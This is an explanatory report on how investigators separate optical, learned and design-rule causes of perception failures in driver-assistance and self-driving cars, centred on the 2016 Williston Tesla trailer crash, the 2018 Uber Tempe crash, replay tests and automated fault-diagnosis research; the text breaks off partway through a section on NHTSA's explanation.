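# Optical and learned causes of perception failures in driving systems: the documented crashes and what investigators concluded

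## How driving systems perceive the road and who investigates their crashes

Many cars now steer, brake and keep their distance using cameras, radar and trained software, and a small number drive without a human driver. A perception failure happens when such a system misses or misidentifies something on the road and the car then does the wrong thing. Explanations usually attribute the failure either to light, weather or optics that kept the object out of the camera's image, or to a trained model that failed to correctly identify an object the image showed. The first problem calls for a better camera and the second for a better-trained network, but the published evidence often fits both explanations.

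The first known death in a Tesla using Autopilot, the company's driver-assistance system, occurred on 7 May 2016 near Williston, Florida, when a Model S drove under the side of a trailer that a truck was hauling across the highway. Tesla said in a blog post, quoted by The Next Web (2016), that neither Autopilot nor the driver noticed the trailer's white side "against a brightly lit sky". WRAL TechWire described this as a failure of the cameras to distinguish the trailer from the sky, but Tesla's word "noticed" doesn't establish that the cause was optical. When the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US regulator of vehicle safety, closed its inquiry in January 2017, it emphasized the images the system used to identify vehicles. According to NHTSA's *Automatic vehicle control systems* (2017), the car's vision chip, the EyeQ3 from the supplier Mobileye, relied on a large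 set of rear images of vehicles to decide what was a target, and the side of a trailer would not be a "true" target in that set.

NHTSA's engineers also described a limit in the car's design, separate from the bright sky and the training data. The car's radar was suited to detecting vehicles moving in the same direction as the Tesla, and the car braked by itself only when radar and camera agreed. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal accident investigator, reported evidence that slightly weakened the optical explanation. Its investigators noted in *Collision Between a Car Operating With Automated Vehicle Control Systems* (2017) that the sun would have been high and behind the car, and that a witness had no trouble with glare. The white side of a trailer can still lack contrast against a bright sky without glare. The images on the car's memory card came from an earlier,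 unrelated event, so the investigators could not see how the camera had recorded the trailer.

### From a pedestrian to the brakes

A car's camera sees a pedestrian at dusk by the daylight, street light and headlight that her clothing reflects towards it. White clothing reflects most of the light that strikes it, and black clothing reflects very little. Fog, smoke and dust scatter light on its way to the camera and reduce the contrast of the image. *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), a letter from NHTSA to Tesla, defines reduced visibility as circumstances that the vehicle cannot clear, such as airborne obscurants or light sources. A footnote adds that wipers may clear ordinary rain, headlights may clear darkness, and exposure compensation may deal with a light shining into the camera. Under that definition, a dark road alone does not excuse a system, because the car has headlights.

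The light then passes through the windscreen and lens. Dirt, water drops or condensation can block or smear it, and a strong light near the edge of the view can scatter inside the lens and wash out the rest of the image. The sensor behind the lens is a grid of pixels that turn light into electric charge. The woman covers fewer pixels the farther away she is. At 100 metres, a person 1.7 metres tall fills about one degree of the view, so a camera with 20 pixels per degree records a figure about 20 pixels high. Even if the optics work perfectly, she may cover too few pixels for the image to be useful.

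Exposure is the time for which the pixels collect light, together with the amplification of their signal. If it is too long, the bright parts of the scene reach the maximum value and lose all detail. A long exposure also blurs whatever moves, while one that is too short leaves the dark parts lost in the sensor's own noise. A scene with a low sun and a shaded pavement needs both a short and a long exposure, so many cameras combine several exposures into one picture. Software then removes noise, adjusts colour and compresses a wide range of brightness into a narrower one. Each of these operations can smooth away a faint figure that was still present in the raw sensor values. This loss belongs with the optical causes, although it happens in software, because the trained model never receives the figure in usable form.

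Next, the detector, a trained network, finds objects in the sensor data and labels them, usually with a confidence score for each label. It has learned from examples that people labelled, and it can fail even when the image is good. It may miss a pedestrian, label her as a post, or encounter a view that its examples never included, such as a person carrying a ladder. Because finding an object and labelling it are separate tasks, NHTSA asked Tesla in a letter for the farthest distance at which the system detects an object and the farthest at which it classifies one, in clear conditions, fog, smoke and glare.

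The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) gives the fullest public account of the remaining stages. It covers the 2018 crash in Tempe, Arizona, in which a test car from the ride-hailing company Uber killed a pedestrian. Uber's software tracked each object, calculated its heading and speed, and classified it as a vehicle, a pedestrian, a bicyclist or "other". Tracking links successive detections of an object into a single path. But when an object's class changed, Uber's software stopped using its earlier positions to predict where it would go.

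Path prediction estimates where a tracked object will go. Uber's software assigned most classes of object a goal, such as following the lane for a vehicle in a lane. Objects classed as "other" got no goal, and the software treated them as stationary, so they affected the car's driving only if they were already in its path. Pedestrians away from a crosswalk had no explicit goal either, but the software could predict a crossing from their measured speed if it kept detecting them and classifying them as pedestrians. A car can therefore detect and track a person and still be on course to hit her.

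The last step is the decision to brake, which did not involve a trained model in Uber's system. Uber's engineers worried that false alarms would make the car brake hard unnecessarily, so they had the software delay braking for one second after it recognised an emergency, while it checked the hazard or the human operator took over. They also capped automatic braking at 7 metres per second squared. At 45 miles per hour, a car travels about 20 metres during the delay and roughly another 29 while stopping at the cap. If braking at the cap could not prevent a collision, the software sounded an alert and slowed the car gradually, rather than braking at the cap to make the impact less severe.

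### What radar and lidar measure

A camera records brightness and colour, so the system has to work out distance by comparing images from two cameras or by using a trained model to estimate it. Radar and lidar measure distance directly by sending out radio waves and pulses of laser light, respectively, and timing the echo. Radar can also measure an object's speed towards or away from the car from the change in frequency of the returning wave.

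Lidar and radar supply their own signals, so they do not need daylight, street lamps or headlights, and a trailer that matches the sky in colour still returns an echo. Fog, dust and heavy rain scatter lidar's laser light much as they scatter visible light, but radar's radio waves mostly get through. Radar gives a coarse picture and is poor at separating objects that are close together. Neither sensor can tell a red traffic light from a green one.

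Uber's test car carried lidar, radar and cameras. Its single roof-mounted lidar had a range of over 100 metres in every direction, or about five seconds of driving at 45 miles per hour. Its eight radars alternated between a narrow scan of up to 180 metres and a wide scan of up to 65 metres. NTSB gave no fixed range for the eleven cameras because the distance at which they could pick out an object depended on its size and visibility. Uber used the lidar mainly to find and classify objects, and the forward camera also read signs and traffic lights.

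A car's sensors affect how investigators classify a perception failure. If the car has only cameras, the system has no other data on a pedestrian who is missing from the image. Lidar may detect her clearly even when the video is too dark to show her, and in that case darkness cannot fully explain the failure. Investigators therefore need the records from every sensor.

### Five verdicts

A perception failure has an optical cause when light, weather, the lens, exposure or image processing leaves an object out of the image or too faint in it to use. For example, when a car comes over a hill into a low sun, the upper half of the image may turn white and hide a grey van ahead. The cause is learned when the sensor data shows the object but a trained model misses it, misclassifies it or has never been trained on such a view. A detector might, for instance, fail to report a man in a carnival costume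 at noon, although he is clearly visible in the recorded frame.

Often the cause is neither optical nor learned. A design-rule cause is a hand-written rule, threshold or stated limit that ignored or discarded something the system perceived or could have perceived. If a maker lets its pedestrian braking work only below 60 kilometres per hour, a car travelling at 70 may show a pedestrian on its dashboard display but will not brake automatically. This category overlaps with the learned one where the maker's aims shaped the training. NHTSA asked a dozen car makers about automatic emergency braking, which brakes without the driver when a collision is imminent, and none had designed it to brake for crossing traffic in models up to 2016. A maker that doesn't intend its system to brake for crossing traffic has little reason to collect pictures of the sides of trailers for training.

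A failure has a mixed cause if either better light or a better model would have prevented it. Suppose a car hits a cyclist without lamps who appeared faintly in the camera image, at the edge of the headlight beam. The cause is mixed if either stronger headlights or a detector trained on more night-time examples would have prevented the crash. The cause is undetermined when the surviving data are not enough to tell the possible causes apart, as when a car hits a deer at dusk and the only data left are the car's speed and brake pressure. A replay test, which reruns the recorded sensor data with one thing changed, can resolve some undetermined cases, but only if the sensor data survive.

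### Who investigates

The engineering body SAE International sorts driving automation into six levels, from 0 to 5. At Level 2, driver assistance, the system steers and controls speed while a human must supervise at all times. Autopilot is a Level 2 system when its steering function is on. A Level 4 system drives itself within set areas and conditions, with no human supervising from the driver's seat. How much a crash investigation has to explain about the machine depends partly on this difference, because investigators can examine the driver's attention after a Level 2 crash, but only the system and the company behind it after a driverless one.

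The NTSB investigates accidents one at a time. Congress requires it to determine the probable cause and issue safety recommendations, but it cannot order a recall. It assigns no blame, and the law bars the use of its accident reports in lawsuits for damages. Its statements of probable cause mostly concern people and organisations. For the Williston crash, it named the truck driver's failure to yield and the car driver's inattention, which it attributed to overreliance on automation. It also found that Autopilot's design had permitted the car driver's long disengagement. For the Tempe crash, it named the operator's distraction by her phone, and listed Uber's poor safety culture, the pedestrian's crossing outside a crosswalk and Arizona's weak oversight as contributing factors.

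Neither statement mentions light, exposure or training images, because the NTSB's purpose is to prevent the next accident. In Tempe it found that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the pedestrian or lessen the impact, which was true whatever had gone wrong in the software. The reports discuss perception in their factual chapters and findings. One of the Williston conclusions is that the control system "was not designed to, and did not, identify the truck". This addresses perception much more directly, but it does not settle whether a usable image of the trailer ever existed.

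NHTSA investigates defects across whole vehicle populations and can order recalls. Its Office of Defects Investigation usually starts with a preliminary evaluation, in which it sends the maker an information request and reviews the answer. According to NHTSA slides on the process, the options are then to recall, close or upgrade. An upgrade leads to an engineering analysis, a detailed technical study that can end in a recall. NHTSA's *Resources Related to Investigations and Recalls* gives target times of eight months for the evaluation and 18 months for the analysis.

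Investigations can take longer in practice. The office opened an evaluation of Tesla's "Full Self-Driving" (despite its name, a system that the driver must supervise) in October 2024, after four crashes in poor visibility, and upgraded it to an engineering analysis in March 2026, 17 months later. In its July 2026 letter, sent during that analysis, NHTSA used its statutory power to demand each crash's video with and without annotations, the vehicle logs, the software version and the time between the last visibility alert and the impact. Investigators could use this material to distinguish an optical cause from a learned one. The public may see only part of the answers, since the agency redacts confidential business information before it adds documents to the file.

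NHTSA's legal question is also narrower than the question of what caused a crash. The agency has to decide whether a defect poses an unreasonable risk, and a system can be defective whichever stage failed. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2024), which opened the investigation, described the problem as a failure of the system's engineering controls to react appropriately to reduced visibility. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), which upgraded it, described a failure of degradation detection, the function that should detect when the cameras' view is poor and warn the driver. Investigators can establish that the warning came too late without deciding whether a better detector would have found the car ahead in the same images. A closed investigation is also weak evidence that there was no defect. When NHTSA ended its Williston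 inquiry without a recall, it wrote that the closing was not a finding that no defect existed.

Makers produce the remaining official records. Most recalls are formally voluntary, as Edmunds' *How NHTSA Gets Cars Recalled* explains, although many follow an investigation. A maker that recalls cars must file a report describing the defect, the events that led to the decision and the remedy. For software faults, this report can be the most explicit published statement of cause, but the company is describing its own product. Since 2021, NHTSA's Standing General Order has also required makers of automated and driver-assistance systems to report crashes, and such reports prompted the 2024 evaluation. These crash reports depend on what the maker can find in its own data. Tesla told the agency that limits in its data and labelling had prevented it from uniformly identifying crashes that occurred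 with the system engaged, and NHTSA believes that some crashes may have gone unreported as a result.

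## Records and tests that separate an optical cause from a learned one

To find out why a car missed an object, an investigator has to trace how the system handled that object at each step, in order. Five questions cover most cases.

1. Does the sensor data survive? If it does not, the verdict is undetermined. The exception is a documented limit that would have blocked the car's response whatever the sensors recorded, which supports a design-rule cause.
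2. Can anyone find the object in the data, by eye, by measurement or with another sensor? If not, the cause is optical.
3. Did the detector report the object early enough? If it did not, although the data showed the object in time, the cause is learned.
4. Did the tracker or a hand-written rule discard the object? A discard by a rule or threshold supports a design-rule cause. If the rule acted on a wrong label from a trained model, the learned cause belongs in the verdict too.
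5. Does a replay test remove the failure? The result can confirm the verdict reached so far or change it, often to a mixed cause.

The order matters because a stage can only be at fault for something that reached it. For example, a detector cannot have failed on a trailer that was missing from its input. If the detector reported the object and nothing discarded it, the fault lies in planning or braking, and the crash was not a perception failure.

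### What has to survive the crash

The public often sees a compressed clip, which may differ a good deal from the images the car's network received. *Edge AI Deployment Beyond Models* (2026), a paper on industrial computers with cameras, notes that a new exposure policy, a mismatch in colour format, a hidden resizing step or a pattern of dropped frames can alter a network's input while the application code stays the same. It recommends capturing raw frames and metadata, and comparing the image processing used in training with that in the deployed product.

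A crash record that could separate an optical cause from a learned one would hold the raw frames from the last several seconds before the crash, the exposure settings, the processed images that went into the network, the detector's labels and confidence scores, the object tracks and the software version. The crash reports that manufacturers file with NHTSA, which are often redacted, contain none of this data.

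Some records don't exist because the system never produced them. In *A Systematic Mapping Study on the Debugging of Autonomous Driving Systems*, Shaw, Pennada and colleagues (2026) reviewed only systems built from separate modules and excluded end-to-end systems, which consist entirely of trained models. They chose modular systems partly because engineers can inspect each stage, and they note that many debugging techniques assume such access. An end-to-end system may have no detector output or tracker to examine, so investigators have to rely mainly on the replay test.

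### Finding the object in the data

An investigator who looks at the frames knowing that a motorcycle was there may see it in a few grey pixels that nobody else would notice. A fairer check is to mix those frames with similar ones that contain no motorcycle and show them to people who don't know what happened.

A less subjective method is to measure the difference between the average pixel values of the object and its background, and compare it with the random variation between neighbouring pixels. Lidar or radar can give the object's position, so the investigator knows which pixels to measure. If lidar recorded the object and the camera did not, the camera's part in the failure is optical, but the investigator also has to ask why the lidar's detector missed it.

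Other detectors provide a further check. *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception* (Vassilev, Hasan and colleagues, 2026), a study from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, tested five publicly available detectors on stop signs, mostly in the driving simulator CARLA. It measured robustness by the mean and spread of the detectors' confidence scores. Fog and a low sun reduced performance most, and the effect grew with distance.

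The same idea could work on a crash recording. If three of five detectors find a pedestrian whom the car's own detector missed, the image was usable. If all five miss her, that suggests an optical cause but doesn't prove it, because networks trained on the same data can miss the same things. All the detectors in the stop-sign study were trained on the same image collection.

The investigator also has to decide which frames count. Vassilev and colleagues tie perception to stopping distance, which they calculate as

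stopping distance = s × r / 3.6 + s² / (250 × f)

where s is the speed in kilometres per hour, r the reaction time in seconds and f the friction between tyre and road. At 48 km/h (30 miles per hour) and with a reaction time of one second, the result is about 26 metres on dry asphalt and 51 metres on wet. A detector that first reports a stop sign at 40 metres is therefore in time on the dry road and too late on the wet one. If the object was still too faint to use when the car reached that distance, a sharp image of it half a second before impact doesn't rule out an optical cause.

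### A constructed example: a white trailer against a bright sky

The figures in this example are invented. Suppose that a bright sky has a luminance of 10,000 candelas per square metre (cd/m², the unit for how bright a surface appears) and that the white side of a trailer has 9,000. A simple camera turns the luminance L into a pixel value between 0 and 255:

pixel value = 255 × min(L / Lsat, 1)

Lsat is the luminance at which a pixel saturates, and a longer exposure lowers it. When Lsat is 12,750, the sky reads 200 and the trailer 180. A gap of 20 levels over a large area is easy to see, so a detector that misses this trailer has failed on a usable image, and the cause is learned. When Lsat is 8,500, both surfaces exceed it and read 255. The camera has stored the same number for trailer and sky, so no later processing can recover the side of the trailer from that frame.

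"White against a bright sky" therefore describes an optical cause only if the image clipped in this way or the difference between the two surfaces was too small to distinguish from the noise. Tesla used similar wording after the Williston crash, and that wording alone is consistent with either an optical or a learned cause.

Fog shows how a difference can sink into the noise without any clipping. Pouladi, Ahsani and colleagues (2026), in *A Task-Driven Evaluation of UAV Detection and Tracking under Synthetic Fog*, add artificial fog to clear pictures with a standard formula:

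I = J × t + A × (1 − t), with t = exp(−β × d)

I is the luminance that reaches the camera, J is the object's own luminance and A is the fog's luminance. The fraction t of the object's light that gets through falls as the distance d and the fog density β increase. If the trailer from the example is in fog as bright as the sky and Lsat stays at 12,750, the difference between trailer and sky becomes 20 × t levels.

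If the fog lets 5% of the light through over 100 metres, a usual definition of 100 metres' visibility, the gap is one level at 100 metres, about four at 51 metres and about nine at 26 metres. With random noise of two levels in each pixel, nobody could pick out a one-level gap in single pixels. Averaging over 400 pixels would make the gap measurable by reducing the noise to a tenth of a level, provided that the noise varies independently from pixel to pixel. On a wet road at 48 km/h, the car would have to act on the four-level gap. Whether four levels are "too faint to use" depends partly on the detector, so measuring the gap can't always show whether the cause was optical or learned.

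Many cameras combine several exposures, so a white patch in the finished video doesn't prove that the raw data clipped. Some networks may receive something closer to the raw sensor values, which Tesla has called photon counting. In those cases, the investigator has to look for clipping in the data the network received.

Two papers on modulo cameras suggest that clipping alone can substantially affect detection. In these cameras, a full pixel starts again from zero, which preserves detail that an ordinary pixel loses to clipping. *High Dynamic Range Modulo Imaging for Robust Object Detection in Autonomous Driving* (2025) tested YOLOv10, a widely used detector, and reported that under extreme saturation the detector did better on modulo images than on ordinary ones, without retraining. *Autoregressive High-Order Finite Difference Modulo Imaging* (2025) tested the same family of detectors on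 the KITTI driving dataset at three simulated levels of saturation, and also reported better detection after software reconstructed the full range of brightness. Since only the image changed, the poorer detection on ordinary images had an optical cause.

### The replay test

In a replay test, investigators can change the image, the software or both, which gives four runs.

| | Original software | Changed software |
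|---|---|---|
| Original image | Repeats the failure. If the failure doesn't recur, the test is not valid. | Shows whether a better model, or a different rule, would have been enough. |
| Corrected image | Shows whether better light or optics would have been enough. | Shows whether both changes together are enough when neither is enough alone. |

The run with nothing changed is necessary because small differences in timing can alter the driving software's output from one run to the next. For this reason, researchers who rerun failures in simulators usually repeat each run several times. Once the failure recurs reliably, the two runs that each change one thing show whether the cause is optical or learned.

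| Corrected image, original software | Original image, changed software | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Failure disappears | Failure remains | Optical |
| Failure remains | Failure disappears | Learned, or design-rule if the change was to a rule |
| Failure disappears | Failure disappears | Mixed |
| Failure remains | Failure remains | Undetermined, unless both changes together remove it |

If the failure disappears only when both the light and the model are improved, the optical fault and the learned fault were each enough to cause it. The investigator should name both faults rather than call the cause mixed, because neither improvement alone would have prevented the crash. If the failure persists after both changes, either the remedies were too weak or the fault lies in a part of the system that the test did not change.

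The software change should be as narrow as possible. A new release may contain a retrained detector, a different tracker and new braking thresholds, so if it avoids the crash, the result doesn't show which change mattered. Uber's re-run of the Tempe recording with newer software raises this problem. Investigators can test for a learned cause by changing only the detector, and for a design rule by changing only a threshold.

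A recording also does not change in response to the car. If the changed software would have braked at 60 metres, every later frame shows the road from a position the car would no longer have occupied. Shaw and colleagues describe this feedback as a general difficulty for debugging, because each module runs hundreds or thousands of times during a drive and its outputs keep changing what the sensors record next. A replay can therefore show that a detector would have reported the pedestrian two seconds earlier, but determining whether the car would then have stopped requires a stopping-distance calculation or a simulator.

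### Where the replay test misleads

A software change can make up for poor optics. In the constructed example with Lsat at 8,500, the side of the trailer is lost, but a retrained detector might still find the trailer from its wheels and the shadow underneath. The car would then avoid the crash with the original image and the changed software. An investigator who had no good way to correct the image would use the table and conclude that the cause was learned, although the camera had erased most of the object.

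*FogDrive* (2026), a synthetic dataset of driving in graded fog, includes a test similar to those in the table above. It compared detectors of the same design, one trained on clear images and others on fog, and also tried running foggy images through defogging software first. The fog-trained detectors matched what the clear-trained detector achieved in clear weather. Defogging improved detection on foggy images in every configuration, but the results stayed well below those of training on fog. By the table, many of the misses in fog would count as learned.

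That result may be right for much of the dataset. *FogDrive* labels vehicles only up to 100 metres away, and visibility is about 165 metres in its light fog and about 100 metres in its moderate fog, so fog at those levels did not completely hide any labelled vehicle. In thicker fog, or for an object beyond the range of visibility, the same result from the table would be much harder to defend.

Pouladi and colleagues found a similar pattern in detecting small drones against the sky at five densities of synthetic fog. Training on foggy images gave the most consistent improvement, and restoring the images helped most when the detector had trained only on clear ones. The benefit of correcting an image therefore depends on the detector's training, so the optical half of the test is not independent of the model.

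The choice of correction matters just as much. *Real-Time Diffusion Relighting as a Neural Sensor* (2026) tried several corrections on computer-generated driving scenes and scored the detector with F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that falls with missed objects and false alarms. On foggy images the uncorrected score was 0.681. Simple contrast stretching raised it to 0.781. A network that scores very well on standard image-quality measures lowered it to 0.579, while the paper's own method, which relights the scene with a generative model, raised it to 0.855. An investigator would have concluded that a better image helped after trying the generative model, but not after trying only the image-quality network.

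An image correction can look clean or score highly for image quality and still be a poor one for this purpose. In *FogDrive*, the defogging method that reproduced the clear image most faithfully did not give the detector its best input. *Adaptive Low-Light Enhancement for Road Anomaly Detection* (2026), which covers unlit and dusty roads in Nigeria, warns that enhancing images for human viewers can harm detection by adding noise, blurred edges and false colours.

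A more serious problem with generative corrections is that they fill in what a scene of that kind usually contains, so a success on the corrected image may come from the correction's own training and not from light that reached the camera. In the relighting experiments, the generative method also introduced artefacts that slightly lowered scores on images that were already easy to read. It is safer to get the corrected image from the same scene under other conditions, either by driving past the same trailer again with a shorter exposure or by rendering the scene in a simulator without the fog. Clipped images in particular need this, because the recording no longer contains the detail a correction would have to restore.

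Changed software can also pass a replay too easily. A detector that reports a pedestrian in every frame would pass any replay of a pedestrian crash, so the investigator should check the changed software for false alarms on ordinary drives. A newly trained model may have learned from the crash recording itself, and its success would then be weak evidence of what the old model could reasonably have done. The investigator should therefore keep the crash out of the training data.

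A report should name the remedies that were tried, because the conclusion about the cause depends on them. The case for an optical cause is weak if it rests on one enhancement program, and much stronger if a second pass with a shorter exposure removed the failure and three retrained detectors did not.

### Automated methods and how often they are right

Since 2025, researchers have automated parts of this procedure, mostly in simulators, where the correct answer is available. *MoDitector* (Wang, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) tested Pylot, an open-source driving system, in the CARLA simulator. It searched for crashes in which only one module (perception, prediction, planning or control) had made errors in the last half second, then reran each crash with that module's output replaced by the correct one. Correct perception prevented 89.2% of the crashes attributed to perception, and correct prediction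 prevented 89.3% of those attributed to prediction. For planning and control the figure was 100%, but the "correct" output there was immediate braking, which would prevent most crashes whatever their cause.

The restriction to a single faulty module excludes many crashes. When Wang and colleagues ran two older testing tools on the same system, 47 of the 98 collisions from one and 190 of the 265 from the other did not fit it, typically because several modules had erred. An error in the detector's log also does not by itself show that perception caused the crash. When the team added artificial errors to the perception output in 100 uneventful drives, shifting or resizing the detected boxes by up to 20% caused a failure in only about 6% of drives, and errors of up to 50% did so in 19%.

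Replacing a system's perception output with correct output can show that a failure arose in perception, but not whether the optics or the training caused it. The replacement bypasses both the camera and the detector, so the test can't separate their effects.

*Hierarchical Fault Localization for Autonomous Driving Systems with Hypothesis Validation* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2026) traces failures further, to the faulty code. Its tool, HINT, uses language models to form hypotheses from a recording, check them against the logged behaviour of each module and compare the code with its design documents. The tests, on Baidu's Apollo driving system, used 63 inserted faults and nine real bugs from the project's history. HINT identified the right module for eight of the nine real bugs (88.9%). Over the whole process, it placed the faulty class, a unit of program code, among its top five candidates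 for seven of them (77.8%). All the faults were in prediction, planning and control, so the tests did not cover failures of detection.

Faults in real recordings are harder to diagnose because nobody inserted them. *From Ambiguous Tickets to Ranked Hypotheses* (Seegers, Kneissl and colleagues, 2026) describes a system of several language-model agents that diagnosed 12 past incidents involving driverless haulage trucks from Volvo Autonomous Solutions. For each incident, the system used a short fault ticket and one vehicle recording, without rerunning anything. Its top three hypotheses included the faulty file in 10 cases, compared with eight for a single agent with the same tools.

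It was harder to judge whether an explanation of the failure was correct than whether the right file had been found. One human expert accepted one of the top three explanations in nine cases, while another did so in four cases. The measured accuracy of root-cause analysis can therefore depend heavily on who marks the answers.

Tickets in the Volvo study often contained the reporter's own theory, and in early trials a single agent tended to adopt it. The study therefore removed the theory from the shared description and gave it to only one agent, which had to look for evidence for and against it. In one case the single agent followed a misleading theory, while in another only the agent given the reporter's theory reached a fully correct explanation. A maker's early statement that the sun blinded the camera also deserves to be tested as one hypothesis among others.

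Other researchers have used models that take both images and text to diagnose failures from video. Gupta, Ciftci and Bansal (2025), in *Unsupervised Discovery of Failure Taxonomies from Deployment Logs*, applied such a model to dashcam videos of car crashes and grouped its explanations into recurring types. They had no expert explanations of the crashes to compare with these. They did have them for a different task, robots handling kitchen objects, where a second model judged that the explanations agreed with the experts' in 76% of simulated cases and 57% of real ones.

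In *CorrectAD*, Ma, Zhou and colleagues (2025) used one model to classify why an end-to-end planner's intended path would have led to a collision and another to generate artificial video of similar scenes, then trained the planner on that video. This corrected 62.5% of failures on nuScenes, a public driving dataset, and 49.8% on a harder company dataset. These rates don't measure whether the diagnoses were correct, since additional training scenes can help a planner even when the stated cause is wrong.

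Diagnosis from video may be least reliable when the cause is optical. *When Should a Failing Robot Ask?* (2026) tested two image-and-text models on recordings of robots whose detection had failed for a known reason, such as a hidden object or a dimmed scene. When asked an open question about the cause, the models were right in 8% and 0% of cases. On the dimmed recordings, neither model mentioned the lighting, and they tended to attribute the failure to the robot's grip or movement. When the question included a one-sentence statement of the relevant fact about the scene and a list of possible causes, the models chose correctly in 90% and 100% of cases. An investigator who uses such a model on a crash should first measure the light and contrast and include the results in the question.

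## The 2016 Tesla trailer collision and its 2019 repetition

At 4:36 p.m. on 7 May 2016, a 2015 Tesla Model S was heading east on US Highway 27A near Williston, Florida, with Autopilot steering and holding its speed. The sky was clear and the road was dry. An oncoming truck pulling a 53-foot (16-metre) refrigerated trailer turned left across the car's lanes. The car hit the right side of the trailer at 74 mph (119 km/h), passed underneath and lost its roof. The driver, who was alone in the car, died.

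The driver's last input came almost two minutes before the impact, when he raised the set speed to 74 mph, 9 mph over the limit. In the data Tesla supplied, the NTSB found no braking, no substantial change in steering and no forward collision warning before the crash. Automatic emergency braking was on but did not activate. The data also contained no record of the system identifying the truck as either a moving hazard or a stationary object.

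NHTSA estimated that the driver should have been able to see the truck for at least seven seconds before the crash, or about 230 metres at 33 metres per second. The agency's crash investigators later measured the view on site with a rented saloon and truck. According to NHTSA's *Special Crash Investigations* (2018), a driver could see the whole truck and the intersection from at least 240 metres before the point of impact, or 7.25 seconds at the Tesla's speed. The NTSB's figure was higher, at up to 10.4 seconds, because it calculated from the road's profile how far apart the two drivers could first have seen each other.

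By the formula given earlier, a car travelling at 74 mph on dry asphalt needs about 114 metres to stop, assuming a friction coefficient of 0.7 and a reaction time of one second. An attentive driver would therefore have had about twice the distance needed to stop.

An automatic braking system had less time to react, because a truck waiting in the median is not yet an obstacle. The truck driver told NHTSA's investigators that he had stopped in the median before turning, and they calculated that he would then have needed at least 6.3 seconds to reach the point of impact. The car struck the truck about 45 feet behind its front bumper. On those figures, the front of the truck entered the car's path roughly two and a half seconds before the impact, when the car was about 85 metres away. Full braking from 74 mph takes about 81 metres, not counting reaction time. A system that waited until the truck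 was in its lane therefore had almost no margin, though predicting the turn would have given it several seconds to respond.

### What Tesla and Mobileye said

Tesla's first public explanation, that the trailer was white against a bright sky, soon circulated in a stronger form. Overdrive's *DOT report on fatal 2016 Tesla crash with tractor-trailer blames limitations*, an article for truckers, said that the trailer had disappeared into the sky and that this kept Autopilot's sensors from detecting it.

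A bright sky does not affect radar, so the radar's failure needed a separate explanation, which Tesla gave. Its chief executive, Elon Musk, wrote on Twitter that the radar ignores whatever looks like an overhead road sign, to avoid false braking. Tesla added that the trailer's high side would have closely resembled such a sign on radar. The trailer's lower edge was about a metre above the ground, with open space beneath it.

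Tesla's account is therefore only partly optical. It also describes a design-rule cause, in which the software discarded an echo that the radar had received. This matters for the classification because the car braked by itself only if camera and radar agreed. If Tesla was right about the radar, even a perfect camera image of the trailer would not have made the car brake.

Mobileye, which supplied the camera's vision chip, said in 2016 that the automatic emergency braking systems of the time were designed to avoid rear-end collisions, not to act on a vehicle crossing from the side. Its statement did not mention the sky. Mobileye expected to offer detection of crossing vehicles from 2018. Later in 2016, it also said that it had warned Tesla before Autopilot's release not to let drivers use it hands-free.

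Both companies had an interest in the explanations they gave. Mobileye described the crash as outside what its product was for, and Tesla suggested an unusual combination of light and paint. Tesla also put the responsibility on the driver, saying in a statement quoted by Insurance Journal (2017) that Autopilot "does not allow the driver to abdicate responsibility". Both explanations may still be correct, but the companies' interests are a reason to look for evidence from other sources.

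### Why nobody tested the bright-sky explanation

Investigators never had the camera's images of the trailer, which would be the obvious evidence. Tesla gave the NTSB 53 recorded variables and the texts of 42 different error messages, covering the 42 hours before the crash. The camera images on the car's memory card had no time stamps and were the unrelated ones mentioned earlier.

The hardware may explain the gap. The car had a single one-megapixel black-and-white camera behind the windscreen, according to the engineering magazine Electronic Design, and the camera's control unit could store images in volatile memory. This memory loses its contents when the power fails, so the frames of the trailer may never have reached the card.

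Investigators also had no independent access to the data that survived. A Tesla representative had taken the card out during a joint inspection with the police, before NHTSA's crash investigators learned of the crash. Those investigators worked from a copy that Tesla had translated from its own format. The NTSB also relied on Tesla's software, because no commercial tool could read the files. It concluded that nobody could analyse or verify such data without the manufacturer's involvement.

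Someone could still have tested the explanation without the original frames, using a car with the same camera and a white trailer at the same intersection on a clear afternoon in early May. NHTSA's investigators went back with their rented vehicles in December, and they measured what drivers could see rather than what a Tesla's camera would record. NHTSA's track tests, described below, did not reproduce the trailer and the sky either.

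### What the sun and the slope suggest

The sun's position is the best remaining evidence about the light. Solar geometry for that place and time puts the sun about 45 degrees above the horizon and almost due west, behind the eastbound car, so direct glare into the Tesla's camera is very unlikely. The NTSB's witness said that glare was not a problem, and he had been driving west behind the truck, facing the sun more directly than anyone else involved except the truck driver.

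The sun's position is a little less conclusive about contrast, on which Tesla's explanation depends. The side of the trailer that faced the car also faced the sun, and NHTSA's investigators noted that the sun was lighting up the objects ahead of the Tesla. A white panel in direct sunlight is normally brighter than a clear sky on the opposite side from the sun. The camera would have recorded the two as equally bright only if the exposure was long enough to clip both, as in the constructed example in the previous section. That could have happened, but it would have required a badly chosen exposure as well as a white trailer.

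The slope of the road raises another doubt, because it affects what the camera saw behind the trailer. According to the NTSB, the road sloped down toward the intersection at a grade of about 2.15%. A driver with a one-second reaction time would have had to start responding at least 114 metres from the intersection to stop in time. At that distance, the road was about 2.5 metres higher than at the intersection, and the camera was roughly 1.3 metres above the road, or about 3.8 metres above the intersection. The truck that NHTSA's investigators rented as a stand-in was also 3.8 metres tall. An object lower than the camera appears below the horizon, so the trailer would have appeared almost entirely against the road, the grass and any vegetation beyond them. The sky could have appeared behind its upper part only as the car got closer.

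This rough calculation assumes an even slope and level ground beyond the intersection, and it can't replace the camera frames. But it makes the bright sky a weaker explanation for the early part of the approach, when detecting the trailer would have helped most. The trailer's size was not the problem either, since a 16-metre trailer seen broadside at 114 metres spans about eight degrees of the view, compared with about one degree for a pedestrian's height at 100 metres.

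### NHTSA's explanation

NHTSA's investigation, PE16-007, opened in June 2016 and covered 43,781 Tesla cars. Its engineers gave their most specific account of the failure in footnote 8 of the closing report. The footnote begins with a trade-off in automatic emergency braking, which is that manufacturers of Teslas and comparable cars design the object classification software to avoid braking for false alarms.

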